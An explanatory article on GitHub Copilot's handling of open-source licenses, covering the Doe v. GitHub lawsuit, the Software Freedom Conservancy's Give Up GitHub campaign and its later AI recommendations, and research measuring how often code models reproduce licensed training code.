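# Open-source community reactions to GitHub Copilot and Doe v. GitHub

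## Copilot, open-source licenses and the lawsuit in outline

GitHub Copilot is an AI coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. OpenAI trained the model behind the first version on public GitHub repositories, the folders in which projects keep their files. Much of the code there is free and open-source software (FOSS), which means its license lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Most FOSS licenses attach conditions. Copies usually have to keep the author's name and copyright notice, and some licenses also require modified versions to stay free.

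The first version of Copilot supplied code without authors' names or legal notices. FOSS advocates have disagreed since 2021 about whether this violates open-source licenses and what to do if it does. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a US charity that supports FOSS projects and enforces their licenses, urged developers to leave GitHub. A group of anonymous programmers filed the class action *Doe v. GitHub*.

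### How Copilot worked

When GitHub (2021) opened Copilot to a limited number of testers, it promised suggestions of "whole lines or entire functions" inside the programmer's editor. According to the preview's product page, GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, an editor extension sent the programmer's comments and code to GitHub's service. There Codex, a model from OpenAI, generated a continuation, which the programmer could accept, edit or reject. The material sent to the model, called the prompt, could be as little as a one-line comment describing the desired function. The service clipped files longer than a few hundred lines, and it did not run the code it suggested, so a suggestion might not even compile.

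Codex was a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next fragment is and adding one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the training text well. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built the research version. OpenAI took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python code, collected in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories. It removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines, or contained few letters or digits. None of the filters the paper lists concerned the code's license. Copilot ran on a separate production version, and GitHub advertised support for dozens of programming languages.

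A model of this kind generates code without looking up stored files, but it can reproduce a passage from its training data if training has made that passage the most probable continuation. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 new programming problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones, which could have been in the training data. Their 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8% of the new problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general-purpose model that preceded it, solved none. In GitHub's own test, the company removed the bodies of Python functions from open-source projects and had Copilot fill them in. Its first attempt was correct in 43% of cases, and with ten attempts it succeeded in 57%. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but some of Copilot's successes may have been recall, because GitHub took the functions from the kind of public code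 on which OpenAI had trained the model.

In the dispute over Copilot, "Codex" means the 2021 model that powered the original Copilot, but OpenAI now uses the name for a different product. *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced a cloud-based software engineering agent, a system that carries out whole tasks with little supervision. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) distinguished this agent from the 2021 model. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), the newer Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers who used it for work such as reports and spreadsheets.

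Copilot has also changed since the early criticism and the lawsuit, which were aimed at a much simpler tool that completed code with one company's model. In October 2026, GitHub released a public preview of a version that takes a goal, runs as many agents as the work needs and returns proposed code changes for review (GitHub, 2026). It can also operate desktop applications if the user approves. Subscribers can choose among models from several companies. In one week of November, GitHub added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (GitHub, 2026), and on November 17 it added two Microsoft models (GitHub, 2026).

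### What the licenses require

Putting code in a public repository does not make it free to reuse. Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes original code, and others need permission to copy it unless the law allows the copying. A FOSS license gives that permission in advance to anyone who keeps its conditions. Attribution is one of the most common conditions. Circuit Judge Eric Miller (2026) explained in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that any copy or derivative of the code must come with a copy of the license, including the author's name and copyright notice.

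Suppose a programmer named Ana Ruiz writes a 20-line function that recognizes dates in several formats. She publishes it on GitHub with a license file that begins "Copyright (c) 2019 Ana Ruiz". Another developer, Ben, copies the function into a 50,000-line accounting program that he intends to sell.

If Ruiz chose the MIT license, Ben can go ahead. MIT is a permissive license, which allows almost any reuse, including in a commercial program whose source code (the form in which programmers write and edit software) stays secret. Ben has to include Ruiz's copyright notice and the three-paragraph license with each copy of his program. Phone apps often do this on a "legal notices" screen. The condition covers "all copies or substantial portions" of the software, so Ben might argue that 20 lines are not a substantial portion if Ruiz's function were a small part of a large library, but he can't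 argue this if the function is all she published.

Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the same 20 lines would place much heavier obligations on Ben. The GPL is the best-known copyleft license. It requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms and make the source code available. Under version 3, Ben has to keep Ruiz's notices, supply the license text and state that he changed the work and when. He also has to license the whole accounting program to his customers under the GPL and offer them all 50,000 lines of its source code. These duties apply only if he distributes the program, not if he uses it privately. If he ships it in breach of the license, Ruiz gets a legal claim against him, but the program does not automatically become free software. He may settle the claim by paying her, complying with the license or removing her function.

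Now suppose that Ben has never seen Ruiz's repository. He types a comment asking for a function that recognizes dates, and Copilot, as it worked in 2021, supplies the same 20 lines without Ruiz's name, her copyright notice or the license text. If the original was under the GPL, there is also no sign that Ben's customers should receive the source code of the whole program. Ben cannot tell whether the code is under MIT or the GPL, or that it has a license at all, so he cannot knowingly comply with the terms.

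When Copilot reproduces code without its license terms, developers who chose the MIT license lose credit. Those who chose the GPL also lose the requirement that derivative works stay under the same license, which was their reason for choosing it, so the early alarm came mostly from the copyleft side. Linux Magazine's *The Latest Challenge to Copyleft* warned that if Copilot's suggestions carry no license obligations, the tool becomes a way to move copyleft code into proprietary programs. GitHub answered that exact copying was rare and that it was building a tracker to flag it.

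How the notice goes missing depends partly on where authors keep it. Some put a copyright line at the top of every file, and others, like Ruiz, use one separate file for the whole project. The research version of Codex was trained only on Python files, so its training data could have included comments at the top of those files but would not have included a separate license file.

### An infringing copy and a missing notice

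The example assumes that Ben needed Ruiz's permission. He needed it only if using the code without it would be copyright infringement, which means copying, adapting or distributing someone's protected work without permission or a legal exception. Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote something, but not the idea, method or result, so Ben may always write his own date function that does the same job. Very short or obvious code may have no protection. As Linux Magazine reported, Julia Reda, a former German politician who works on copyright reform, pointed out early in the Copilot debate that copying an excerpt can infringe only if the excerpt is original enough in its own right. Twenty lines may or may not be original enough. Ben could infringe without intending to, or even knowing that Ruiz exists.

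The main exception in the United States is fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the copyright holder's consent. Courts decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. If a use is fair, the copier needs no license under copyright law and doesn't infringe by ignoring the license's conditions, though a plaintiff may still argue that the license is also a contract. With Copilot, fair use can come up both when a company copies code to train a model and when the tool gives a user lines that match somebody's work. A court could find that the training was fair use and still find that a particular output infringes.

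Copyright management information (CMI) is information attached to a work that identifies its author, owner or license terms. Ruiz's copyright line and the text of her license are both CMI. Congress protected CMI in 1998 in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Joe Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, describes the rule as a ban on intentionally removing an author's name or a copyright notice from a copyrighted work. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case and welcomed the outcome.

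The relevant provision, section 1202(b), is somewhat broader than that summary. It forbids removing or altering CMI without authority, and distributing works or CMI knowing that the CMI has been removed or altered without authority. In every case, the person must also know that the act will cause, help or hide an infringement. In a civil suit, having reasonable grounds to know this is enough.

Removing a copyright notice and infringing a copyright are separate wrongs, and either can occur without the other. If Ben sells his closed program with Ruiz's GPL function inside and her copyright line still in place, he infringes her copyright without removing her notice. A magazine licensed to publish and share a photograph may still violate section 1202(b) if it deletes the photographer's name from the file and passes the file on, knowing that this will make piracy easier.

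A claim about CMI also differs from an infringement claim in practice. The owner of an American work normally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, which many FOSS authors never do, but most courts have not required registration for a CMI claim. The DMCA sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, so a defendant with millions of users could owe an enormous sum. Congress also made fair use a defense to infringement but put no matching clause in section 1202. A CMI claim was clearly attractive to programmers who objected above all to the loss of their names.

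It also had a weak point, because Section 1202(b) forbids removing information but imposes no general duty to add it. When Copilot produces Ruiz's function without her name, one can say either that the tool stripped the name from her code or that it wrote new text that never included it. The appeals court took the second view.

### The lawsuit and its dates

Four dates frame the dispute:

- June 29, 2021: GitHub releases Copilot as a technical preview.
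- June 21, 2022: GitHub (2022) begins selling it to individual developers for $10 a month or $100 a year, and offers it free to verified students and to maintainers of popular open-source projects.
- November 3, 2022: programmers file the class action in federal court in Northern California.
- September 16, 2026: the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, affirms the dismissal of the claim under section 1202(b).

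The plaintiffs are five programmers, J. Doe 1 to 5, who published code on GitHub under various licenses and seek to represent everyone in the same position. They sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor. Their claims included removal of copyright management information (CMI), breach of the open-source licenses as contracts, fraud, unfair competition, and violations of privacy law. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of these claims in May 2023.

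The plaintiffs did not claim ordinary copyright infringement, so the appeals court did not have to decide whether training a model on public code is fair use. Miller noted that, before the appeal, two rounds of dismissals and amendments had reduced the complaint to one DMCA claim and two breach-of-contract claims. The appeals court considered only the DMCA claim, and its ruling left the contract claims with Judge Tigar.

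## The Software Freedom Conservancy's critique and the Give Up GitHub campaign

Nine months before the programmers sued GitHub, the SFC published a critique of Copilot by its policy fellow, Bradley Kuhn, titled *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (Kuhn, 2022). Kuhn asked whether an AI coding tool leaves people with more or less freedom to copy, share and modify their software, and he described one he would welcome. Anyone could reproduce its model and train it further, and the model, its training data and its output would all be under copyleft. Copilot's makers had instead used copyleft code to train a model that outsiders could not inspect.

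GitHub had more or less confirmed that Copilot was trained on copyleft code. It reported that the text of the GPL had appeared more than 700,000 times during training. One project can contain several copies, so this is not a count of GPL projects, but there were almost certainly many.

Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said publicly that training on public data is fair use and that the output belongs to the person operating the tool. Kuhn thought the law was far less settled. The closest American case he could find was *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which a federal appeals court in 2015 let Google copy whole books so that people could search them and see short excerpts. He argued that GitHub could have built a similar search tool for code, which would have led programmers to the right repository, where they could read the license and comply with it. Copilot instead gave them code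 without the repository. Kuhn added that fair use is a defense, so GitHub had to prove it and copyleft activists did not have to disprove it.

Kuhn also suspected that the model itself was a "work based on" the GPL code in its training data, the GPL's term for what its conditions cover. He admitted that nobody could tell without examining the model. Even if he was right, it isn't clear what the license would have required of GitHub, because the ordinary GPL's main obligations begin with distribution, and GitHub kept the model on a server. He thought only a court could settle such questions, and that until then activists should read copyleft as broadly as copyright allows.

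Kuhn's practical worry was for Copilot's users. Some had already got it to produce a substantial amount of distinctive GPL code and then suggest a non-copyleft license for it. Friedman had told users that the output was theirs but had not promised to defend them if the original author complained. Kuhn expected the danger to grow as Copilot got better at supplying complete solutions, although a better model might also copy less. He advised users who wanted to avoid infringing others' copyrights to "simply avoid Copilot".

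Kuhn did not think this was an emergency. He wrote that AI usually moves slowly and that it seemed unlikely to replace ordinary programming rapidly. He was wrong about the speed, which largely explains why the SFC's advice later changed. By October 2025, almost 80% of new GitHub users were using Copilot within their first week, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025).

### Three questions and a year of waiting

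The SFC first put its questions to GitHub and Microsoft in private. Kuhn dates the first inquiry to June 2021, the month of the technical preview, and a video call followed in July. The companies' representatives could not answer on the call but promised to do so soon. After six months without a reply, Kuhn published his essay. Three weeks later the SFC set up a committee of experts and a public discussion, and GitHub ignored its invitation to take part. In June 2022, the month GitHub began selling Copilot, the SFC reminded the company that it was still waiting. Kuhn and Gingerich (2022), in *Give Up GitHub*, the post that launched the campaign on June 30, listed three questions:

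1. What case law supports Friedman's claims about fair use and ownership of the output, and what is the companies' full legal analysis?
2. If anyone may train a model on any code regardless of its license, why did GitHub use only FOSS and leave out Microsoft's own code, such as Windows and Office?
3. Which licenses, copyright holders or repositories were in the training set, and if GitHub won't provide a list, why not?

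GitHub replied a week after the reminder, but only to explain why it had not answered. It wrote that a broader conversation about the ethics of such tools "seemed unlikely to alter" the SFC's stance. Kuhn and Gingerich, the SFC's director of compliance, concluded that GitHub replies only to people it expects to persuade. That is a fair reading of the sentence they quoted, but GitHub had another reason to stay quiet. The SFC enforces licenses, in court if necessary, and few companies would share their legal analysis with such an organization in advance. Kuhn had urged similar caution on his own side in February, when he told copyleft activists to keep their planned arguments to themselves.

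The question about Windows and Office is probably the most awkward for GitHub. Microsoft could answer that it left this code out to protect trade secrets, not because of copyright. But the companies had told the SFC that the model contained no copies of the software it was trained on. If that was true, Microsoft had less to fear from training on its own code, though a model might still pick up secret methods without copying any text. The question does overstate the case by implying that the training code was "only FOSS". Kuhn had been more careful about this in his essay, where he noted that public code can include code that anyone may read but that carries no free license.

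OpenAI had published the total number of repositories for the research version of Codex, but authors couldn't use that total to check whether their own code was included. Kuhn and Gingerich guessed that GitHub's records weren't good enough to produce a list of the repositories, but admitted they were speculating.

### What the campaign asked for

Kuhn and Gingerich called on all FOSS developers to leave GitHub. The SFC ended its own use, which required little change because it already kept its main repositories on its own servers and used GitHub for copies. It also stopped accepting new member projects that had no long-term plan to leave GitHub. Existing members could stay on GitHub, and the SFC offered to help any that wanted to leave. WP Tavern's *Software Freedom Conservancy Calls for GitHub Boycott* listed Git, BusyBox, Homebrew and phpMyAdmin among the members at the time, so some widely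 used software was exempt.

Software Freedom Conservancy's *Give Up GitHub!* (2022) appealed first to leaders of important projects, hiring managers and developers with secure jobs, who could leave most easily. It acknowledged that employers might expect newcomers to have a GitHub profile. Developers who weren't ready to leave could put a notice in their project's README, the file visitors see first, and ask other projects for a way to contribute without GitHub. For those who were ready, the page listed two hosting services, Codeberg and SourceHut, and several programs for running their own site.

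Copilot was only one of the SFC's grievances, and most of the others were older. GitHub's software is proprietary, and unlike its competitor GitLab, the company offers no free version that projects can run themselves. Git, the program that records changes to code, was designed to work without a central site, but GitHub has built features around it that tie projects to one. Kuhn and Gingerich saw a repeat of SourceForge, once the most popular host, which made its own code proprietary in 2001 and slowly lost major projects. The SFC also objected to GitHub's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and accused GitHub's executives of disparaging copyleft for years.

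These complaints do not depend on the one about Copilot, since GitHub would still be proprietary even if a court ruled that training is fair use. Moving a project elsewhere also does not keep its code out of training sets. Codeberg has complained that AI companies' crawlers regularly put its servers under heavy load, and the SFC has had similar trouble with its own sites. Leaving GitHub could put pressure on Microsoft, which is how Kuhn and Gingerich presented it, but it did little to protect the code of anyone who left.

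### Who left GitHub, and why

WP Tavern called the early response to the campaign "tepid". Some developers found Copilot useful, and others thought training a model on public code was like a person learning by reading it. GitHub kept growing, and in October 2025 it reported more than 180 million users, 36 million of whom had joined in the previous twelve months, according to heise online.

That total is weak evidence about the SFC's audience because it also counts students and programmers at companies that never publish code. The SFC's README protest notices are no better, since projects that use them are usually still on GitHub. The SFC's own members don't provide much evidence either, because the SFC let them stay. Established FOSS projects that did leave, and the reasons they gave, are more useful evidence.

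The programming language Zig moved from GitHub to Codeberg in November 2025. The Zig Software Foundation's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) blamed a general decline in quality and above all GitHub Actions, the service that automatically tests changes to a project's code. Actions was choosing jobs seemingly at random and had fallen so far behind that even changes to the main version of Zig went unchecked. The foundation also hoped fewer people would break its ban on AI-written contributions once GitHub was no longer urging them to file bug reports with Copilot.

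Gentoo, a Linux distribution, began moving its GitHub mirrors (copies of its repositories) to Codeberg. PC Gamer quoted Gentoo as saying the move was "mostly because of the continuous attempts to force Copilot usage for our repositories". The magazine also discussed Microsoft's demand for training data, but the quoted complaint is about pressure to use Copilot.

Other developers decided to leave because they found GitHub unreliable. In April 2026, Hashimoto (2026) announced in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub* that he was moving his terminal program elsewhere. He had opened GitHub nearly every day for 18 years and clearly regretted leaving. Linuxiac's *Ghostty Developer Loses Confidence in GitHub’s Reliability* attributed the decision to outages and workflow failures. Hashimoto was talking to commercial hosts as well as open-source ones, so he was not following the SFC's principles. Developers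 of tools for the Haskell programming language have also started moving to Codeberg, and the organizer of their new group there called GitHub "increasingly unstable" in *Haskell on Codeberg*.

None of these projects moved mainly because of licensing. Zig and Gentoo objected to Copilot as a nuisance to maintainers, who run a project and review contributions. The campaign may have made Codeberg better known, but is hard to credit with any of these moves.

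The SFC's own complaints have since shifted in the same direction. In the 2026 version of its campaign page, *Give Up GitHub!*, the SFC protests that Copilot now generates bug reports and proposed code changes and that users cannot opt out. It also accuses GitHub of spreading disinformation about a California law on AI transparency, which the SFC considers imperfect but reasonable. The page still includes the original complaint about ignored licenses.

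### The cost of leaving

The main objection in 2022 was that the SFC was asking people to give up more than a place to store files. On the Linux news site LWN, the commenter tchernobog (2022) pointed out that Git by itself has no bug tracker, automated testing or code review interface. Another commenter, flussence (2022), predicted that the campaign would change nothing because people "want better service, not lectures and scaremongering". The Zig and Ghostty departures tend to support flussence, since bad service finally drove both projects away.

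Codeberg and its competitors can supply many of the missing features, but the people are harder to replace. *But can you give up GitHub?*, by a developer who shares the SFC's moral objections, says that far too many programmers are used to GitHub's way of proposing changes for email to replace it. Maganti (2026), in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, argues more generally that there are plenty of places to host a repository but very few to host a community, because GitHub gives projects a shared pool of accounts and habits, and ways for strangers to find them. Leaving can also cost money. Much of Zig's income came from donations through GitHub Sponsors, and the foundation had to ask those donors to switch to another service.

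The SFC accepts most of this. It tells developers that GitHub will be harder to give up than Facebook, and that it doesn't blame anyone who struggles to leave. It replies that this difficulty is the lock-in it objects to, and that people in strong positions have to leave first so that others can follow. This is a good answer for a famous project whose contributors will come along, but much less help to a small one that depends on strangers finding it. For the longer term, the SFC is counting on Forgejo, the free software behind Codeberg, whose developers are trying to make its services work across many separate sites.

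In July 2026, Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144 to bar projects written mostly by AI. Codeberg says it will probably leave alone any project with an active community or a significant history from before AI, and will tolerate small experiments, but that projects written and maintained with heavy use of AI might no longer be welcome. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who wants GitHub to have competition, objected in *Codeberg Divides* (Ronacher, 2026) that he needs a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral toward open-source projects, and that a democratic one can be worse at this than a corporation. His concern became more pressing in August, when SourceHut (2026) decided to change its terms to restrict AI use. Codeberg and SourceHut were the two alternative hosting services the SFC had listed in 2022, and they were tightening their rules while the SFC was relaxing its advice.

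### From avoiding Copilot to using AI tools in some cases

Within a few months of its launch, the expert committee reached an encouraging preliminary finding that developers could build an AI coding tool that respects FOSS licenses by default. The committee took much longer to say what such a tool would look like. Zacchiroli, Gingerich, Sullivan and the SFC's executive director, Karen Sandler, described the work at a conference in August 2024, in *Report from the AI-Assisted Programming and Copyleft Committee*. The committee's joint statement followed on October 25.

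Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes an ideal tool that would consist entirely of FOSS, including the model. Its makers would identify all the training data, which would be public and under FOSS licenses. The tool would help users work out which license terms apply to its output and add the necessary notices. It would also warn them when it had repeated part of its training data. People would use it to write FOSS, never proprietary software. That last condition is hard to combine with the others, because a FOSS license lets anyone use a program for any purpose.

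The committee knew that no existing system came close to its ideal. It avoided writing a minimum standard because it feared companies would use one to get approval for products they already sold. This left programmers without advice about the tools they had, and by 2025 member projects and supporters were regularly asking the SFC for guidance. In November it brought together half its staff and a group of volunteers as "The LLM Elephant in the FOSS Room" (an LLM is a large language model). Software Freedom Conservancy's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026) explains that by then they all thought bans alone were no longer a good strategy.

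The SFC published the group's 14 recommendations on June 18, 2026 (Software Freedom Conservancy, *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations*, 2026). They are listed in order of importance. The first is that the FOSS community should "support, not just tolerate" people who reject AI tools outright, and the second is that nobody should have to use these tools. The second also condemns employers who order their staff to use them. *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* says that projects may refuse AI-assisted work but should not shun the people who submit it. Contributors who use AI should review the code thoroughly, disclose which system they used and how, and keep records of their sessions.

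The biggest change is in the eleventh recommendation, where the SFC now calls using AI systems, including proprietary ones, an appropriate strategic compromise when they can "massively accelerate FOSS improvements". It still detests proprietary tools, but it points out that FOSS developers have used them to write free software for nearly fifty years. A footnote lists Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot, as one example of such a system. A developer who follows the SFC's current advice might therefore use a Copilot product while moving her project off GitHub, and then find that Codeberg won't host it.

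The SFC has not declared these tools legally safe. It says the courts will need years to settle the question, and it warns against jumping to the conclusion that AI tools are "copyright-washing-machines". In the meantime, it recommends putting generated code under a copyleft license. This makes sense if the code might derive from a GPL project, since the result at least stays free. It doesn't guarantee compliance, because one copyleft license may be incompatible with another and the original author is still not credited.

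Many social media replies to the Software Freedom Conservancy's (SFC) announcement were furious, and several came from people who said they had respected the organization until then. A few people thanked the SFC or said it had got most things right. People who reply to such posts aren't a representative sample of its supporters. The critics thought no use of current AI systems could be ethical, given the energy they consume, the labor behind them and the companies that profit. Some said they would keep shunning contributors who use AI.

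Kuhn answered many of his critics himself. He compared shunning AI users to the way free software activists once treated users of Apple and Microsoft products, which he now considers both cruel and a mistake, since kindness might have won more of them over to Linux. His critics replied that someone who uses a MacBook mostly affects herself, while AI-written contributions affect everyone else in the project. Kuhn disagreed about the MacBook, because proprietary file formats and services also draw in other people. He also insisted that a project may reject AI contributions with a form letter, as long as it is polite.

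One commenter asked why anyone should treat the tools as an acceptable compromise now if nobody knows yet whether AI output launders copyleft code or contaminates the projects that accept it. The SFC's own reasoning makes this objection difficult to dismiss. Kuhn told another critic that he had a year of notes on the legal questions and would publish more, because the subject was too complicated for a single statement.

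## Whether code from Copilot must carry attribution

The worry that AI tools launder copyleft code involves three questions, which people in the dispute over Copilot have often run together:

- Does the output copy code that copyright protects?
- Do license duties begin earlier, when a company trains a model on the code or sells access to it?
- Should FOSS advocates want copyright to reach that far?

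Someone might think that Copilot sometimes copies protected code, but also that training on the code was lawful and that broader copyright would harm free software.

### The early examples

In July 2021, Armin Ronacher, the programmer who later criticized Codeberg's AI rules, posted an example that soon became famous. According to Slashdot's *Mixed Reactions to GitHub's AI-Powered Pair Programmer 'Copilot'*, Copilot had apparently reproduced a routine from the game Quake III Arena, including a swear word in a comment. The routine quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number, a common calculation in 3D graphics. Its owner, id Software, had released it under the GPL, but Copilot suggested a different license. The example proved that Copilot could copy code, but it was poor evidence of how often this happened, because the routine is so well known that the training data probably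 contained many copies.

Tim Davis, who writes software for sparse matrices (grids of numbers that are mostly zeros), made a more troubling complaint in October 2022. He wrote that Copilot "emits large chunks of my copyrighted code, with no attribution, no LGPL license", in a post that *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao et al., 2024) cites. The LGPL is a weaker form of the GPL, mainly for code libraries. Many users recognized the Quake routine on sight, but few would recognize sparse-matrix code. Davis had turned on the setting that blocks suggestions matching public code, so GitHub's filter had apparently missed his.

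GitHub's own figure for such copying was 0.1% of suggestions. TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?* attributes it to research by Albert Ziegler that GitHub published. At that rate, a programmer who saw 50 suggestions a day would see a copy about once every four working weeks. The figure describes a model that GitHub replaced long ago.

### How often newer models copy

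Copying is hard to count because two programmers who solve the same small problem may write nearly the same code. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that would exclude coincidence. They had a model with public training data complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that were almost certainly not in it. Text similarity alone did not separate the two groups, because the model's output occasionally matched a function in the second group perfectly.

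The rule has four conditions. The original function must have more than ten lines in its body and a cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of separate paths through the code) above three. The output must score above 0.6 out of 1 for text similarity and share at least one identical comment with the original. In the first test 24 outputs met the rule, and in a second test 33 more did, all of them copies of functions in the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers then examined the 33 without knowing where they came from. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

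For the benchmark itself, Xu and colleagues collected 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files whose opening comments name a license. They gave 14 models the start of each function and asked for the rest. Whenever the result met the rule, they asked the model which license applied. These were some of the results:

| Model | Outputs that met the rule | Correct license, permissive code | Correct license, copyleft code |
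|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | no cases |

The failure on copyleft licenses rests on only 25 cases across all 14 models, two of which got the right answer. Copyleft code made up 27% of the benchmark but only about 6% of the copies, possibly because some developers remove it before training. StarCoder2's developers checked licenses file by file, and their model copied no copyleft functions in this test. Nearly all the copies therefore came from permissively licensed code, whose authors mainly stand to lose credit.

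These percentages don't measure the rate in everyday use. Models are more likely to memorize functions that appear in many projects, which raises the percentages. The strict rule lowers them because it doesn't count a copy without its comments. The models also date from 2024.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, dealt with coincidence differently. They compared each of four open models with an earlier version of itself, saved before a later round of training on the functions in question. A function counted as memorized only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one did not. This made a large difference on one set of Python functions, where the later version of OLMo-3-32B produced near-copies of 1.6% but the earlier version had already produced near-copies of 1.2%. Across the models and five programming languages,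 between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions counted as memorized nearly word for word.

Coding agents now write much more than single functions. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) had 13 recent models rebuild 186 public projects from written specifications, without internet access. The researchers then calculated what share of the 12-token sequences in each new program also appeared in the original, counting words, numbers and symbols as tokens. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that share was above half in 30 projects and above three-quarters in 13, with a high of 98%. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 were not much lower. Eight models never exceeded half on any project, and the highest share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 14%.

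Asking a model to rebuild an existing project makes it more likely to reproduce code from that project, so the test is far from typical programming work. The new programs were usually much shorter than the originals, so a high share doesn't imply a copy of the whole project. The researchers also work at Meta, whose own model had the lowest maximum, 11%. Even so, these results make it hard to say in general that copying is rare. The amount of copying depends on the model, and Copilot now offers a successor to Fable 5.

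Memory also explained little about which models did well. Fable 5 succeeded slightly less often on the projects where its code overlapped most with the original, while Opus 5 did about ten percentage points better on them. GPT-5.6 Sol came third overall with hardly any overlap, so a strong coding model apparently doesn't need to copy this much.

### What filters and references can do

GitHub's filter compares a suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match. A later feature, code referencing, can show the suggestion with links to the matching repositories and their licenses. With those links, Ben in the earlier example could have credited Ana Ruiz. The links are less useful when several repositories contain the same code under different licenses, because the oldest copy may not be on GitHub and someone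 may have removed the license notice from another copy.

Both tools look for matching text, so they can miss paraphrased code. To measure how much text comparison misses, Meeus and colleagues had a coding agent run the original function and the model's version on ten inputs. They counted the two as equivalent if they behaved identically at least 80% of the time. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, the models reproduced the behavior without closely matching the text, while their earlier versions could not reproduce it. Text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that the behavioral test caught. The behavioral test takes at least two minutes per function on average, which is too slow for suggestions that appear as someone types. Asking another language model to judge equivalence was cheaper, but it caught only 68% of cases when set to raise few false alarms.

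Meeus and colleagues say that any leak of this kind would violate intellectual property rights. That is too strong for published FOSS, because code that a model writes afresh, using a method it has learned, may not need attribution. But renaming variables and moving a few lines doesn't make a copy original, and no filter can identify exactly where a copy becomes original work.

Other tools try to find the author after the model has written the code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes one that searches the training data for the most similar passages and shows the user who wrote them. It requires access to the training data, which most companies keep private. The SFC's ideal of public training data would remove that obstacle. Even then, the most similar passage isn't necessarily the one that influenced the output. *CodeGenLink* (2025)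 describes a tool that looks for the likely origin and license of generated code.

For now, users are responsible for most of the checking. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) says that researchers must make sure AI-generated code doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Kuhn complained in 2022 that Copilot left this job to its users and gave them almost no way to do it. Users now have better ways to check, at least for close copies.

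### Whether training creates license duties

GitHub makes two independent claims, that training is fair use and that the output belongs to the user. Whatever a court decides about training, GitHub can't give users rights in code that belongs to somebody else.

Kuhn suspected that the GPL covered the model itself, and asked why GitHub would bring up fair use at all if it believed the model was free of any such claim. This inference is weak, because lawyers routinely prepare a second defense in case the first fails. His distinction between Google's book search and a tool that writes code is more persuasive. It counts against the view of Felix Reda (2021), a copyright reformer then publishing as Julia Reda, that the Google case had made clear that American law allows people to collect protected works for automated analysis. Reda's argument was stronger for Europe, where a 2019 directive permits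 automated analysis of protected works whatever their license, though owners can opt out of commercial uses in a machine-readable form.

In July 2021 the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, issued its *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot*. The call covered fair use and infringement, and also whether it might be unfair for a proprietary company to build a service on free software even if the law allows it. The foundation received 22 papers and published five, without endorsing any of them. One of the five was Kuhn's essay. He had written most of it by August 2021, only weeks after the preview appeared, which helps explain why it was so tentative.

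In *On the Nature of AI Code Copilots*, Fitzpatrick asked whether a model is more like source code or the executable file a compiler produces from it. The GPL requires people who distribute an executable to offer its source, so calling a model "compiled" training data would make it easier to argue that the license covers the model. Fitzpatrick decided that a model is much closer to source code, since developers can keep modifying it through further training. He still concluded that Copilot broke copyleft licenses when it returned training code verbatim. He argued against fair use mainly because Copilot is a commercial product, but courts weigh several factors, and many commercial uses are fair.

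Fitzpatrick also considered whether GitHub's users had already given permission. The site's terms let GitHub analyze uploaded code and share it with other users, but not sell it or use it outside the service. He thought Copilot fell outside those terms. Brown, a lawyer quoted by Slashdot, suspected that GitHub could reasonably argue the opposite, at least against the person who had uploaded the code. That qualification is important in FOSS because anyone may upload a copy of somebody else's project, and an uploader can't sign away the original author's rights.

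### Whether free software should want this protection

Reda's main argument was that a win for FOSS advocates would extend copyright. Copyleft relies on copyright to require sharing, but any extension of copyright also strengthens everyone who uses it to stop sharing. Reda pointed to European press publishers, who had lobbied for control over even single sentences from their articles, and thought programmers who demanded control over the smallest excerpts of code were endorsing the same idea. Most of the short pieces that Copilot repeated were probably not original enough for protection.

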